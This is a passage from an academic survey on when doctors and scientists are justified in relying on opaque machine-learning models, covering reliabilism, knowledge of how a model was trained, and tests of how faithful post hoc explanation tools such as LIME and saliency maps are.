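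Durán seems to want background knowledge to do more than this. He compares the network to Ptolemy's astronomy, which made accurate predictions while misdescribing how the planets move. But an astronomer using Ptolemy's tables could be justified in believing that Mars would appear in a certain place that night without being justified in believing Ptolemy's account of its motion. Similarly, Wu and Zhang announced a "law of normality for faces of non-criminals", and a scientific law needs more support than a set of correct classifications. Durán's extra requirement is reasonable if it applies only to scientific claims of this kind, but if it also applies to each output, reliability is not enough. London would presumably reject the requirement for individual outputs, since doctors used lithium successfully without a theory connecting it to mood.

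Durán accepts that scientists can be justified in believing the output of an algorithm with no basis in theory if they later assess the output against existing knowledge and test it, for instance in clinical trials. But when an algorithm suggests a drug that then succeeds in trials, the trials justify the belief that the drug works, and the algorithm's reliability hardly matters.

### Trust in systems that nobody can explain

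In *Trust, Explainability and AI*, Baron (2025) defends reliance on opaque systems by distinguishing kinds of trust. Some kinds plausibly require an explanation, but Baron argues that nobody should place those kinds of trust in AI, and that the kinds appropriate for AI do not require one.

In the 2025 ABC radio interview *AI, reliability and trust*, Baron gave the example of trusting someone to look after a cat. The owner may expect the sitter to act out of goodwill or a sense of obligation, and that expectation is reasonable only if she understands why he acts as he does. Baron accepts that the same would apply to a machine. But he thinks current AI systems have no minds, and so no goodwill, which makes this kind of trust a mistake whether or not anyone can explain them. A weaker kind of trust means relying on something without constantly asking whether one should. He thinks good evidence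 that a system works is enough for this weaker trust.

Baron imagines someone who finds an alien device in a field and discovers that it recommends recipes that suit her taste. If it keeps doing this well, she can reasonably go on relying on it, even if explaining it is impossible in principle. People can test a diagnostic system more systematically, by measuring its accuracy for patients in America, Europe and Australia without looking inside it. *Trust in AI* (2022) goes further, claiming in its subtitle that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, while "black-box interaction" is both.

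Ning Fan replied to Baron that explainability is necessary for AI to be trustworthy. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, describes the disagreement as one about induction. Baron thinks that people can appropriately trust an unexplainable system if they have a sound inductive basis, and Fan thinks that opacity disqualifies it. One can build a strong argument for Fan's conclusion as follows:

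1. A person can reasonably stop questioning a system only if she has some idea of when to start again.
2. To have that idea, she or someone she depends on must know roughly what makes the system work.
3. Nobody knows this about an opaque system.
4. So nobody can reasonably stop questioning an opaque system, however good its record.

This is attractive because people who know how something can fail also know when to check it again. People who trust a ladder know that rotten wood or soft ground could make it fall, so they check it again after a wet winter. The owner of the alien device doesn't know whether cold weather or a new kitchen might make its advice worse, and her past success with it doesn't show her which changes to worry about.

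The argument's weak point is its second premise. People can also find out when to worry by testing a system under different conditions. A hospital that tries a model on images from several makes of scanner will learn which scanners' images the model handles badly, even if nobody learns why. Such tests cannot reveal a problem with conditions that nobody thought to vary, which supports Fan's side. This limitation is a reason to keep monitoring an opaque system more closely than one whose weaknesses people understand, but it isn't enough to disqualify the opaque system.

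Robertson also sides with Baron, whose case he considers stronger than Fan allows. Baron grants that explanations make reliance easier, and he is open to the idea that society might be morally better off in the long run if people relied less on systems they do not understand.

In *Response to our reviewers* (2021), Durán and Jongsma list a related and common worry about their 2021 article, that computational reliabilism is necessary but not sufficient for trust. The reviewers are probably right if trust involves goodwill or responsibility, but that does not show that relying on an output requires anything beyond reliability.

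### Past success and unusual cases

In *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, Duede (2022) gives a more technical argument against relying on past success alone. Duede accepts that scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, but denies that a good record is enough to justify them. The record of deep learning in general doesn't justify reliance, because nobody knows how many attempts to train a reliable model have failed. A particular network's record on held-back test cases is better evidence, but researchers usually take those cases from the same source as the training cases, so a network that does well on them may do badly on cases from other sources.

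This can happen because training can produce many networks that do equally well on the test. Suppose two networks are each right about 95% of ordinary cases, but one is right about every case of some rare kind and the other is wrong about all of them. If the rare kind makes up 1% of the test cases, the networks score 95.05% and 94.05%. In a test of 1,000 cases, a gap that small could easily be due to chance. In a clinic where half the cases are of that kind, the networks would score 97.5% and 47.5%.

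Unusual cases may also be more common than one would expect from a test. Duede notes that data in many fields have fat tails, meaning that extreme values occur far more often than on a bell curve. Cases can be unusual in so many ways that even a large test set will miss many of them. If scientists could see what the networks had learned, they could discard those that relied on patterns unlikely to hold elsewhere, but opacity largely prevents this.

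Scientists rely on many instruments that they do not fully understand, so Duede has to explain why networks are different. Seventeenth-century astronomers could justifiably rely on their telescopes without knowing how the lenses magnified, because a stable physical process connected what they saw to the sky. No such process directly connects a network's output to the world. Computer simulations lack one too, but scientists know the equations behind a simulation and when the methods for solving them work. With a network, they know the arithmetic but not what principles, if any, it carries out.

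Duede's distinction exposes a weakness in London's comparison with drugs. Lithium presumably acts through much the same chemistry in every hospital, even if nobody can describe how. The asthma rule depended on how hospitals treated asthmatics, which a hospital could change overnight. Two networks could have identical test scores even if one had learned something as stable as the appearance of a tumour and the other something as changeable as an admissions policy.

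Still, Duede is arguing against people who rely on a record alone. The argument works against someone who trusts a good test score in a new setting with no reason to think that the setting resembles the test conditions, but London and Durán both ask for more than a good score. London wants tests on several datasets that reflect the variety of real conditions, followed by trials, and Durán wants expert knowledge and scientific debate. Duede also says that opacity does not matter where scientists can verify the outputs independently. Peters points out that every induction carries some risk of error, even in science done entirely by humans, so the possibility of a surprise cannot by itself make reliance unjustified.

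### Reliable over which cases?

People must decide which differences matter before they can say that two settings are alike. This is the generality problem that Goldman raised for reliabilism. Whether a doctor is justified in believing an asthmatic patient's low risk score depends on whether we describe the process as predicting death for pneumonia patients, for asthmatics, or for asthmatics whom the hospital will send home.

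Choosing the narrowest possible description does not help. A process defined by every detail of this patient and this visit has only one output, so it is either always right or always wrong, and every true belief would be justified. Alston's definition includes the phrase "an appropriate range of cases" but does not specify what makes a range appropriate. In a 2024 paper that Durán quotes, Buijsman says nobody can state how reliable a process is without a way to determine that range.

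A sensible rule would be to judge an output by the model's record in the narrowest group for which we have some reason to expect a different error rate. Doctors know that asthma changes the care a patient gets, so they should check the model's record with asthmatics who get the care they are considering. But narrow groups contain few test cases. If 40 patients in a test set of 4,000 have some condition, a perfect record on those 40 rules out only error rates above about 7%, by the same standard as before. A perfect record on all 4,000 would rule out rates above 0.1%. The rule also requires someone to know which groups to check, which they have to learn from medicine, the history of the data or the model itself.

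The same problem arises for software that people can read. Engineers reused guidance code from the Ariane 4 rocket on the Ariane 5. The new rocket had a different flight path, and its horizontal velocity was too large for the format the code used to store it. About 37 seconds after launch, the rocket veered off course and self-destructed. Durán says that formal verification, a mathematical check of the code, would have found the fault. The code had been reliable on Ariane 4 flights, but nobody had adequately checked that Ariane 5 flights would be similar.

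A more recent example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. Durán reports that it succeeded in the United States, but that only a fraction of its outputs matched the judgement of local doctors in South Korea and Denmark. This shows that hospitals elsewhere could not assume it would work as well as it had in the United States, although disagreement with local doctors does not prove that the system was wrong.

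Humphreys instead objects that an error rate treats all errors alike. Suppose a face-recognition program has identified suspects correctly for years and then places an innocent person at a crime scene. Humphreys thinks an error this serious can be a reason to stop regarding the program as reliable, even though its error rate has hardly changed. Durán answers that such errors occur when a reliability indicator is inadequate, incorrect or missing, and he proposes conditions under which people should suspend or revise their assessment.

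The objection combines doubt about the program's reliability with concern about the harm a mistake could do. If investigators trace the error to a cause that will affect other cases, they have learned that the program is less reliable for those cases. If they find no such cause, the next identification is about as likely to be correct as before. They may still demand more evidence before acting on it, because a mistake could send someone to prison.

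### Whether the user needs evidence

Durán's definition requires the algorithm to be reliable, but it does not require the user to know that it is. Suppose two hospitals buy the same reliable model. Doctors at one have studied its trials, while doctors at the other relied on its brochure. Under the definition, both groups are equally justified in believing its outputs. Yet the second group would have been just as confident in a useless model with the same brochure. They are in much the same position as BonJour's clairvoyant, Norman.

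Durán's writings are unclear on whether justification requires somebody to check the indicators of reliability. In *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism* (2023), Durán says that people have justification when they have identified the appropriate indicators, which implies that somebody has to look for them. The 2025 definition requires only that people used indicators in making and maintaining the algorithm.

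The version that requires evidence is more plausible for a hospital choosing a model. Reliabilists developed their theory for processes such as sight and memory, which people do not choose and mostly use without checking. A hospital can choose among models and read the test results first. A doctor need not read them herself, because she can depend on a regulator or colleagues who have, as she does with drugs. But someone must have evidence, and it must concern patients like hers. This evidence could include trial results or the records of developers' decisions that Ratti and Graves recommend, and none of it needs to explain an individual output.

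### Opaque methods in astronomy

Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, describe what this evidence might be in a science where researchers cannot get near the objects they study. The Event Horizon Telescope combines radio telescopes around the world to make images of black holes. Its data are so sparse and noisy that very different images fit them. The analysis is also slow; an image the team published in 2024 used data from 2018. Machine learning might be faster, but much of it would be opaque.

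Doboszewski and Elder start with a simpler case from the Hubble telescope. Volunteers found 1,488 asteroid trails in its images. Researchers trained a classifier on these trails and ran it on the full archive. It flagged 2,487 possible new trails, and the scientists confirmed 1,701 of them. They did not need to know how the classifier recognised a trail, but they did need to check its results, since they could not confirm nearly a third of them.

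Doboszewski and Elder use cases like this to derive conditions for relying on an opaque method. Researchers should train it on a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities and keep track of biases that their choices might introduce. They should also test it in a domain they have already explored by other means. If they do all this, they can rely on it for further observations of the same kind. To rely on it in a new domain, they must also find that its results agree with those of independent methods.

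The condition about training data rules out some methods that do very well in tests. In one cosmology project, researchers trained a network on simulated galaxies to estimate the density of matter in a simulated universe. It could do this to within about 10% from a single galaxy, but it failed on galaxies from a different set of simulations. A test on held-back galaxies from the original set would not have revealed this problem.

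Doboszewski and Elder consider their view close to computational reliabilism, and they see little reason to demand explanations when the conditions hold. But researchers cannot tell from a test score alone whether the conditions hold. They also have to know what they trained the method on and whether a check that seems independent actually is.

PRIMO, a machine-learning method for imaging black holes, produced an image of the black hole in the galaxy M87 about twice as sharp as the original. It does not use a neural network, and its algorithm is less opaque than many alternatives. However, the extra detail comes from patterns in 30,720 simulated snapshots and is finer than the telescope can resolve. PRIMO's developers also chose the simulations partly using a mass estimate from the original image, so agreement between the two images is not independent confirmation. Doboszewski and Elder therefore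 advise against relying on the extra detail, though they would accept a more opaque method that researchers had checked against independent results.

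## The case for knowing how a model was trained and where it applies

A doctor cannot tell from a model's good test score which patients the score holds for. To judge that, she has to know something about where the model came from, just as astronomers have to know which simulations they used to train an imaging method. Theunissen and Browning base their account of justified reliance on this knowledge. They argue that a doctor may be justified in using a system without any post hoc explanation if she knows in outline how it works, how its developers trained it and in which contexts it works. They also claim that without this background, neither an accuracy score nor a post hoc explanation will mean much to her. The first claim is that the background can be sufficient and the second is that it is necessary, so either could be true without the other.

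### The melanoma classifier

Their example is a neural network that Esteva and colleagues presented in 2017 for recognising melanoma, a skin cancer, in photographs. The philosopher Emily Sullivan had already used it in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* to argue that opaque models can help people understand the world. A dermatologist can know a good deal about the network even though she cannot follow its computation.

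| What the dermatologist knows | What this supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors first judge moles by their appearance, and the network works from photographs of moles | The photographs contain information that bears on the diagnosis | Whether the network uses that information |
| The developers trained it on photographs with accurate labels | It had correct answers to learn from | How well it learned |
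| The developers report that it classified new photographs better than dermatologists did | It learned well, at least for photographs like those | Whether her own photographs are like those |
| Most of the training photographs showed white skin | Its success may not extend to darker skin | How much worse it does there |

The facts about skin colour matter most when a dermatologist is assessing a particular patient. Sullivan calls the network unreliable on other skin tones, while Theunissen and Browning say only that it is probably less reliable. The cautious wording is better, because a network trained on few dark-skinned patients might still do well with them. But until someone tests this, a dermatologist with a dark-skinned patient has an undercutting defeater, meaning that the classification may be correct but she has little reason to believe it.

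She would not have gotten this warning from a heat map. It might highlight the mole just as it would on light skin, and it does not show which photographs the developers collected.

Theunissen and Browning point out that doctors defend their reliability in much the same way. A dermatologist would say that she learned from pictures under a supervisor, that she is most comfortable with certain conditions on certain types of skin, and that she makes mistakes but is usually right. She would not describe what goes on in her visual system. The comparison is good, but medical schools have trained many dermatologists in similar ways, and people know roughly how those dermatologists turned out. With neural networks, as Duede observed, nobody knows how many attempts have failed.

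### Link uncertainty

Sullivan asks when scientists can use an opaque model to understand something in the world. The answer depends on what Sullivan calls link uncertainty, a lack of scientific and empirical evidence connecting the model to what it represents.

Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which is much simpler than a neural network, illustrates this. Schelling wanted to know why so many cities are racially segregated. He placed two kinds of coins on a board and moved any coin if fewer than 30% of its neighbours were of its own kind. After several rounds, the coins had separated into clusters. This showed that mild preferences could segregate a city, but not that they do. To find out whether they do, researchers had to study how people choose where to live, and they found some limited evidence in the early 1990s. Knowing more about how the model was implemented, even whether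 Schelling had used a computer or a checkerboard, would not have helped them.

Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque. The melanoma classifier has a strong link because doctors already know that a mole's appearance is evidence of cancer. Deep Patient, which learned from the records of about 700,000 people, has a weaker link, although it predicts 78 medical problems, including schizophrenia, more accurately than competing models. It had unexpected trouble predicting diabetes without complications. Its developers suspected this was because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so the frequency of tests reveals little. This suggests that the network partly tracks doctors' earlier decisions to order tests.

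In the remaining case, researchers trained a network to predict sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites. Given five pictures of each person, it correctly identified which of two men was gay 91% of the time. The researchers took this as support for a theory that hormones in the womb influence sexual orientation. But many of the features the network used were cultural, such as grooming and the way people pose for dating profiles, and unrelated to those hormones. Sullivan concludes that opacity cannot be what limits understanding here, since people learn much more from the melanoma network than from this one.

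That conclusion does not carry over directly to reliance, which requires less than understanding. Even if Deep Patient partly tracks test orders, it may correctly predict who will become ill, at least while doctors keep ordering tests as before. A doctor could be justified in believing its prediction without learning anything about what causes the disease. Evidence about the link matters to her mainly because it indicates where the network is likely to remain accurate.

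Theunissen and Browning also draw a stronger conclusion from the melanoma example than Sullivan does. Sullivan relies on heat maps to check that a classifier is not using a proxy. One network, for example, told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. Knowing how developers trained a network does not rule out such a proxy. If doctors had more often laid a ruler beside moles they found suspicious, the network might respond to the ruler, and everything the dermatologist knows about the network would still be true. So the example supports relying on an output without an explanation of that output, but it does not show that the developers could have done without explanation tools.

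Some of Sullivan's critics argue that evidence about the link cannot be separated from knowledge of the model. Someone who discovers that a network responds to snow has learned something about the network as well as about its connection to wolves. In *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity*, Sullivan (2022) responds to a similar challenge from Michael Tamir and Elay Shech. Sullivan grants that people must know a model's general goal, but thinks they usually also know enough about its main decision points and can check the rest from outside, for instance by comparing the model with others.

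How much people need to know about a model may depend on what is at stake. *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* (2022) argues that when errors would do more harm, people need stronger external validation and more transparency about the model's inferences. On that view, knowing how a model was trained reduces the need for explanations in ordinary cases but does not remove it in the most serious ones.

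### Institutional explanations

Theunissen and Browning generalise from the melanoma example to what they call an institutional explanation. It describes what the people behind a system wanted it to do, how medical professionals shaped its design, why it suits the setting where doctors will use it, and how the institution will keep it accurate.

Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease shows why some people want an account of how a model was trained and where it applies. Its developers trained it on sharp, well-lit, perfectly centred images, and it was about 90% accurate, roughly as good as a human. In clinics, many images were blurred, dark or off-centre. The system did much worse on these and sometimes could not read them at all, so it became a burden to the nurses who had to use it. If the clinics had been given a description of the training images, they would have known to test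 the system on their own images first.

An institutional explanation also has to cover when someone will check the system again. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many hospitals used an algorithm from the company Epic to predict which patients would deteriorate, although nobody had tested it independently. Theunissen and Browning think using it was arguably no riskier than the alternatives at the time. Eight months later, the virus, the patients and the treatments had all changed, and Theunissen and Browning think continuing without independent tests was no longer acceptable. However, their argument about the early period supports using the model more than believing its outputs, because having no better option does not make those outputs more likely to be true.

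Theunissen and Browning support the claim that this background is necessary with Helen Nissenbaum's observation about surgery. Patients accept a consent form because they already trust the institution of medicine, with its long training, certification and peer oversight, and without that trust the form would not reassure them. Theunissen and Browning argue that an accuracy score likewise helps a doctor only if she already has good grounds to trust the people who designed and deployed the system.

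This is true of a score she reads in a company's brochure. But a hospital can also run the model on its own patients and count the errors, and then it has to trust its own staff rather than the company.

### Choices that developers must defend

Ratti and Graves (2022) describe in more detail what developers should disclose. They accept much of London's case for judging medical AI by careful testing, but they think an individual doctor lacks the resources to evaluate a model and that regulators, such as the US Food and Drug Administration, should do it.

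They also reject London's comparison with drugs. Like Buijsman, they think a model is more like an instrument, such as a stethoscope or a brain scanner. They stress that people design instruments for a purpose, so someone who claims to have the right instrument must show both that its design suits the purpose and that it achieves the purpose in practice.

The distinction between a tool's effect and its purpose helps to explain what they want. A pneumonia model has the effect of giving each patient a risk score, while its purpose might be to help a hospital decide who gets intensive care. Ratti and Graves describe three options for assessing whether the effect serves the purpose:

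- **Option A:** explain how the algorithm turned its inputs into an output, as many supporters of explainable AI would want.
- **Option B:** measure only how well the tool performs, which is close to London's position.
- **Option C:** explain how the developers built the tool and why their choices suit its purpose, and measure its performance as well.

They favour Option C and divide the work of building a model into six stages, each of which involves choices:

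1. *Selecting the problem.* A system that reads medical records could extract diagnoses that doctors have already made, or it could find suitable patients for a clinical trial.
2. *Acquiring data.* To train a model to recognise a rare disease, developers may need to include far more patients with the disease than its frequency in the population would suggest.
3. *Understanding and preparing the data.* Removing unusual records may make the data cleaner, but those records may belong to a group of patients who need separate attention.
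4. *Developing the model.* Developers choose settings such as the number of layers in a network, sometimes after long experiment and sometimes because a default was convenient.
5. *Validating it.* They have to decide how to balance missed diagnoses against false alarms.
6. *Deploying and monitoring it.* They have to design a display that doctors find easy to use and will not misread.

Ratti and Graves want developers to justify these choices as well as document them, because technical considerations rarely settle them. They draw on Thomas Kuhn, who thought that criteria such as accuracy and consistency influence how scientists choose between theories but don't dictate the choice, since the criteria are imprecise and can conflict. Developers face similar conflicts. To represent poorer districts in their data, they may have to accept scanned records with many gaps, and no formula determines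 how many gaps are too many.

Knowing why developers made a choice can also help a hospital decide how to use a model. Suppose the hospital learns that half the patients in the training data had a disease because the developers added extra cases. It then knows to check before assuming that a 50% score means one of its own patients has an even chance of having the disease.

Ratti and Graves admit that their scheme simplifies by treating a team as if one person made every decision. They also say that worries about opaque algorithms in medicine are justified, so they do not propose replacing every explanation of an algorithm with an account of its training.

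### Design publicity

Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020), in *Transparency as design publicity*, want similar information to reach the public. They define design publicity as communicating what people need to judge whether an algorithm's decisions are justified. Developers should state the system's goal, how they translated it into something measurable, how well the system achieves it, and whether it applies the same rules in every case.

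The translation of a business goal into something a model can predict is easy to overlook. An airline that wants to predict which customers it will lose could count someone as lost if they bring in no revenue for a year. Or it could require that they have also stopped flying, so that people travelling on free tickets are not counted as lost. The developers would be predicting different things under the two definitions, although the business goal is the same.

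Loi and colleagues also imagine a stadium that uses face recognition to keep out terrorists. The vendor treats turning away an innocent fan as just as bad as letting in a terrorist, so it trains the system to classify as many people correctly as possible. Some invented figures show what could go wrong. If one of 50,000 fans is a terrorist, a system that admits everybody is right about 49,999 people, or 99.998%. A system that catches the terrorist but also stops 50 innocent fans is right about 49,950 people, or 99.9%. By the vendor's measure, the system that stops nobody is better. Security experts could object if the vendor published its measure, but they could not detect the problem from a high score alone, or from an explanation of why the system stopped one particular fan.

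Loi and colleagues mainly ask whether decisions are acceptable from an impartial point of view. That differs from asking whether an output is true, but their demand for consistency matters to both questions. If a developer retrains a model, the old test results may not describe the new version. Loi and colleagues want developers to announce such changes in high-stakes systems. They add that it seems technically possible to prove that a system is following the same rules even if nobody can understand them.

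### Two readings of the pneumonia case

Theunissen and Browning think the problem in the pneumonia project was that doctors misunderstood what the model predicted. The doctors assumed its scores compared patients who got the same care. Theunissen and Browning doubt that a list of influential features would have helped. The list would have included asthma but not aggressive treatment, which was not a single feature. With an institutional explanation, the doctors could have learned what level of care the scores were based on.

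Ratti and Graves describe the problem as a mismatch between what the model did and what it was meant to do. The hospital needed to know each patient's risk independent of current medical practice, but the training data recorded who died under current practice. They say the only way to discover this was to document thoroughly how the model was built and to justify the choices behind it.

Both readings identify what a hospital needed to know, but neither fits how the team found out. They read a rule about asthma, and the kind of feature list that Theunissen and Browning dismiss could have alerted them to the same problem.

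The project's documentation is a useful test of Ratti and Graves's claim. In *How Values Shape the Machine Learning Opacity Problem*, Sullivan (2022) quotes an assumption from a 1997 paper by Cooper and colleagues that a patient with a very low chance of dying in hospital would also have a very low chance of dying at home. Ratti and Graves want this kind of statement on record, but it fails for the patients who survive because of intensive care. Sullivan thinks an especially astute observer might have noticed the risk.

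But the assumption includes nothing about asthma, chest pain or chronic lung disease. People could learn from the documentation what sort of fault to look for, but they needed readable models to see which patients it affected.

### Three uses of training knowledge

Across these examples, knowing how a model was trained can help support a claim that it is reliable, identify the cases that the claim covers, and provide defeaters, though it does not do all three equally well.

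Knowing how a model was trained gives only indirect evidence that it is reliable. Accurate labels and relevant data make it more likely that the model has learned its task, but a model trained on both can still depend on a ruler in the photographs. Knowledge of training is more useful for finding defeaters, because one serious flaw may be enough to undermine an output. A doctor who knows that the pneumonia records reflect the effects of intensive care has a defeater for an asthmatic patient's low score, even if she doesn't know how the model combined its inputs.

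To decide which cases a claim about a model covers, people need to distinguish the training data, which suggest where the model may fail, from the test data, which establish whether it does. If developers trained a melanoma model mainly on light skin but later showed that it works well on dark skin, a dermatologist can use it for both. If they trained it on every skin tone but tested it only on light skin, she still lacks direct evidence of how well it works for her dark-skinned patients.

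### Training knowledge and test results

Without test results, an account of how a model was trained is not enough to justify relying on its output. Duede's argument implies that the same training can produce one network that has learned its task and another that has learned a shortcut, and that an account of the training would fit both.

None of the main defenders of this position really denies that test performance matters too. Theunissen and Browning call Durán's computational reliabilism essential for making a system accurate, and object only that it concentrates on the laboratory. Ratti and Graves include performance measures in Option C. Their position is most plausible as the claim that knowing how a model was trained, together with good test results, can be enough to justify relying on its output.

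It is harder to show that knowing how a model was trained is necessary. Suppose a hospital tests a model on a large random sample of its own patients, then uses it on the same kinds of patients under the same conditions. The hospital has direct evidence of how often the model is right for them, even if it doesn't know how the developers trained it. It must still know how it chose the sample and whether its patients or its care have changed since the test.

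Still, knowing how a model was trained can reveal weaknesses that its average accuracy hides. The hospital might test a melanoma model on 1,000 patients, of whom 20 have dark skin. If the model is right about 931 of the other 980 but only 12 of the 20, its overall accuracy is 94.3%. That figure would give the hospital no reason to check the results for the 20 separately, but a note that the training photographs showed mostly white skin would.

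### Whether this is just reliabilism

Durán counts the records that Ratti and Graves ask for as one kind of reliability indicator. He places them under expert knowledge, a category that also includes the skills of people such as doctors and chemists who help test a system without understanding its code. He also replies that documentation is never complete. Programmers do not document every line, and even if they did, that would not guarantee that anyone understood the code, and the documentation would still leave out many of the small disagreements and unspoken habits that influence how a team works.

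This is a good objection to treating documentation as proof that a model is reliable, but a weaker objection to using documentation to find the model's limits. A dermatologist does not need a complete record to learn that most of the training photographs showed white skin. The more serious problem is that developers cannot record a choice they did not notice making. If nobody on a team realises that the photographs of suspicious moles tend to include rulers, the record will leave this out, and readers will have no sign that anything is missing.

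Durán is right that knowing how a model was trained justifies belief in its output largely because it bears on whether the model is reliable. But those who argue for having this knowledge also want doctors, regulators or the public to have evidence of reliability, which his 2025 definition does not require. The knowledge also helps people work out which cases a reliability claim covers. Durán himself says a model may be reliable only locally, and people need some knowledge of its history to guess where that reliability ends.

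A reliabilist can accept both additions and keep the basic theory. The disagreement is then mostly about who must have the evidence, and less about what makes it good.

### Explaining a system and explaining an output

Theunissen and Browning can call their account an explanation without conceding the case to people who demand explanations. Loi and colleagues also speak of a design explanation, which describes a thing by its purpose and the choices that serve it. For example, it is ordinary to explain a chair's flat seat by saying that its maker wanted people to sit on it. But Holm's Explanation View requires an account of why a model gave a particular output, and a description of the model's purpose and training usually does not provide one.

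Knowing how a model was trained can sometimes also help explain its outputs. The history of the pneumonia data helps explain why asthmatic patients in general got low scores, and does so better than a list of features could. A doctor could not use that history to work out how much asthma contributed to one patient's score compared with age or blood tests. But to decide whether to believe the score, the doctor may need the history more than the contributions.

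A further question is whether general knowledge about a model can justify believing one of its outputs. Loi and colleagues argue that if an algorithm has a justified design and people apply it consistently, each resulting decision is justified, even if it rests on a mistaken prediction. Their argument is about procedural justice and does not settle what anyone should believe, but a similar point holds for belief. A dermatologist who knows that a classifier is usually right about patients like hers has a reason to believe its output for this patient, unless she knows of something that sets the patient apart.

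Evidence that a system works justifies relying on it only for patients in the group that the evidence covers. Theunissen and Browning describe a friend of one of them who had finished a gruelling course of chemotherapy. Her doctors pressed her to accept another round because a machine-learning system predicted that it would significantly reduce the chance of the cancer returning. They could not say how the system had been trained, which cancers it was most reliable for, what factors it used or when anyone had last evaluated it. To rely on its prediction for her, they needed evidence that it worked well for her type of cancer, which a list of factors alone would not have provided.

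## Whether post hoc explanations report what the model did

Even if the doctors who recommended more chemotherapy had obtained a list of the factors behind the prediction, they would have needed a reason to think it was accurate. Nobody can check such a list directly against an opaque model's computation, so researchers have tested explanation tools indirectly. The results vary with the tool and with what someone wants to learn from it.

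### How the tools work

The simple model that LIME fits is a local surrogate, meaning that it imitates the original only near a single case. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, describes the procedure. For a rejected loan application, it goes roughly like this:

1. LIME makes many copies of the application and alters the salary, debt or credit score in each.
2. It runs the original model on every copy and records the outputs.
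3. It gives more weight to copies that closely resemble the real application.
4. It fits a linear formula to the weighted results.
5. It lists the features with the largest coefficients in that formula as the most important ones.

In the fourth step, LIME looks for a linear formula $g$ that keeps the weighted error

$$\sum_z \pi(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z)\bigr)^2$$

small, where $f$ is the original model, $z$ runs over the copies and $\pi(z)$ is the weight of each copy. For a photograph, LIME makes the copies by covering parts of the picture in grey.

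Researchers also call heat maps saliency maps. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how quickly the score for a label such as "tumour" would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. The software calculates this for each pixel and colours the pixels where the score would change most. Variants include SmoothGrad, which averages the maps for several noisy copies of the image, and Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline image, often all black, to the real one.

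A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. Software searches for such a change, usually a small one. Suppose a lender scores applicants by doubling their income and subtracting their debt, both in thousands, and approves anyone who scores at least 50. An applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 20 scores 40. Raising her income to 35 would get her the loan, and so would cutting her debt to 10. Both explanations are correct, and so are many others. Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, point out that explanations are almost never unique, and this is most obvious with counterfactuals.

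### One multiplication, several explanations

A model that multiplies two numbers shows how an explanation can be accurate and still mislead. Let

$$f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$$

and suppose someone wants to explain the output at the point $(1,0)$, which is 0. A local surrogate needs some nearby points:

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| 1.1 | −0.1 | −0.11 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
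| 0.9 | −0.1 | −0.09 |

The linear formula that fits these points best is $g = x_2$, which gives $x_1$ a weight of 0 and $x_2$ a weight of 1. Its error at these points is never more than 0.01. The gradient at $(1,0)$ gives the same two weights.

The model uses $x_1$ to determine how much $x_2$ matters, but someone reading this explanation would probably conclude that it ignores $x_1$. Raising $x_2$ by one would raise the output by 3 if $x_1$ were 3, and lower it by 1 if $x_1$ were −1. The explanation is correct about what happens if $x_1$ alone changes, since the output stays at 0 as long as $x_2$ is 0. But it misleads someone who wants to know whether the model uses $x_1$.

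Integrated Gradients gives other answers. It assigns 0 to both features with a baseline of $(0,0)$, but $\tfrac12$ to $x_1$ and $-\tfrac12$ to $x_2$ with a baseline of $(0,1)$. These calculations are all correct, but they compare the same point with different baselines, so a person who doesn't know which baseline the software used cannot interpret the results.

### Maps that hardly depend on the model

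In this example, we can check the explanations because we know the formula. Schuster and Boge (2025) observe in *How can we trust opaque systems?* that with a large network there is usually no correct explanation to compare them with. Researchers can still set up situations in which a faithful explanation would have to change.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, did this by taking trained image classifiers and replacing their learned numbers with random ones, starting with the layers nearest the output and working back until every layer was random. After each step they made new saliency maps and compared them with the originals. In another test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks to memorise the shuffled labels. These networks reproduced the shuffled labels for more than 95% of the training images but did no better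 than chance on new images.

A map that shows what a network learned should look very different if the network's weights are randomized or if it is trained on shuffled labels. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed both tests. Guided BackProp, which discards negative values as it works back through the network, produced nearly the same maps when the weights were random. For a network trained on shuffled labels, it still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as one might expect if the network had learned to recognize digits.

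Randomising the top layers scrambled which pixels Integrated Gradients marked as counting for the label and which as counting against it, but the outline of a bird remained visible in the map. Someone judging by eye could easily have thought the map explained a working network. Adebayo and colleagues compared several of the maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without training, and found them strikingly similar.

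A follow-up, *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), found that methods that leave the gradients unmodified respond to randomisation, so only particular methods fail the test. But passing is only a minimum requirement. A program that turned a network's numbers into a meaningless pattern would also pass, since the pattern would change whenever the numbers did.

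### Looking for a fault nobody suspects

Explanations are supposed to reveal shortcuts that nobody had thought to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether they do in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They deliberately built faulty models using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. For one model, they pasted a hospital tag onto the hand X-rays of all the children who had not reached puberty, so that a network could learn to rely on the tag instead of the bones. For others, they added stripes or blurred the background. They counted a model as faulty if adding the tag, stripes or blur to other images changed the output to the matching label more than 85% of the time.

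The maps highlighted the tag fairly well when the researchers knew about it and looked at images containing it. On a similarity scale where identical images score 1, the maps for the hand X-rays scored between 0.65 and 0.81 against an ideal map showing only the tag. The maps were much less useful for the blur, even when the researchers knew it was there.

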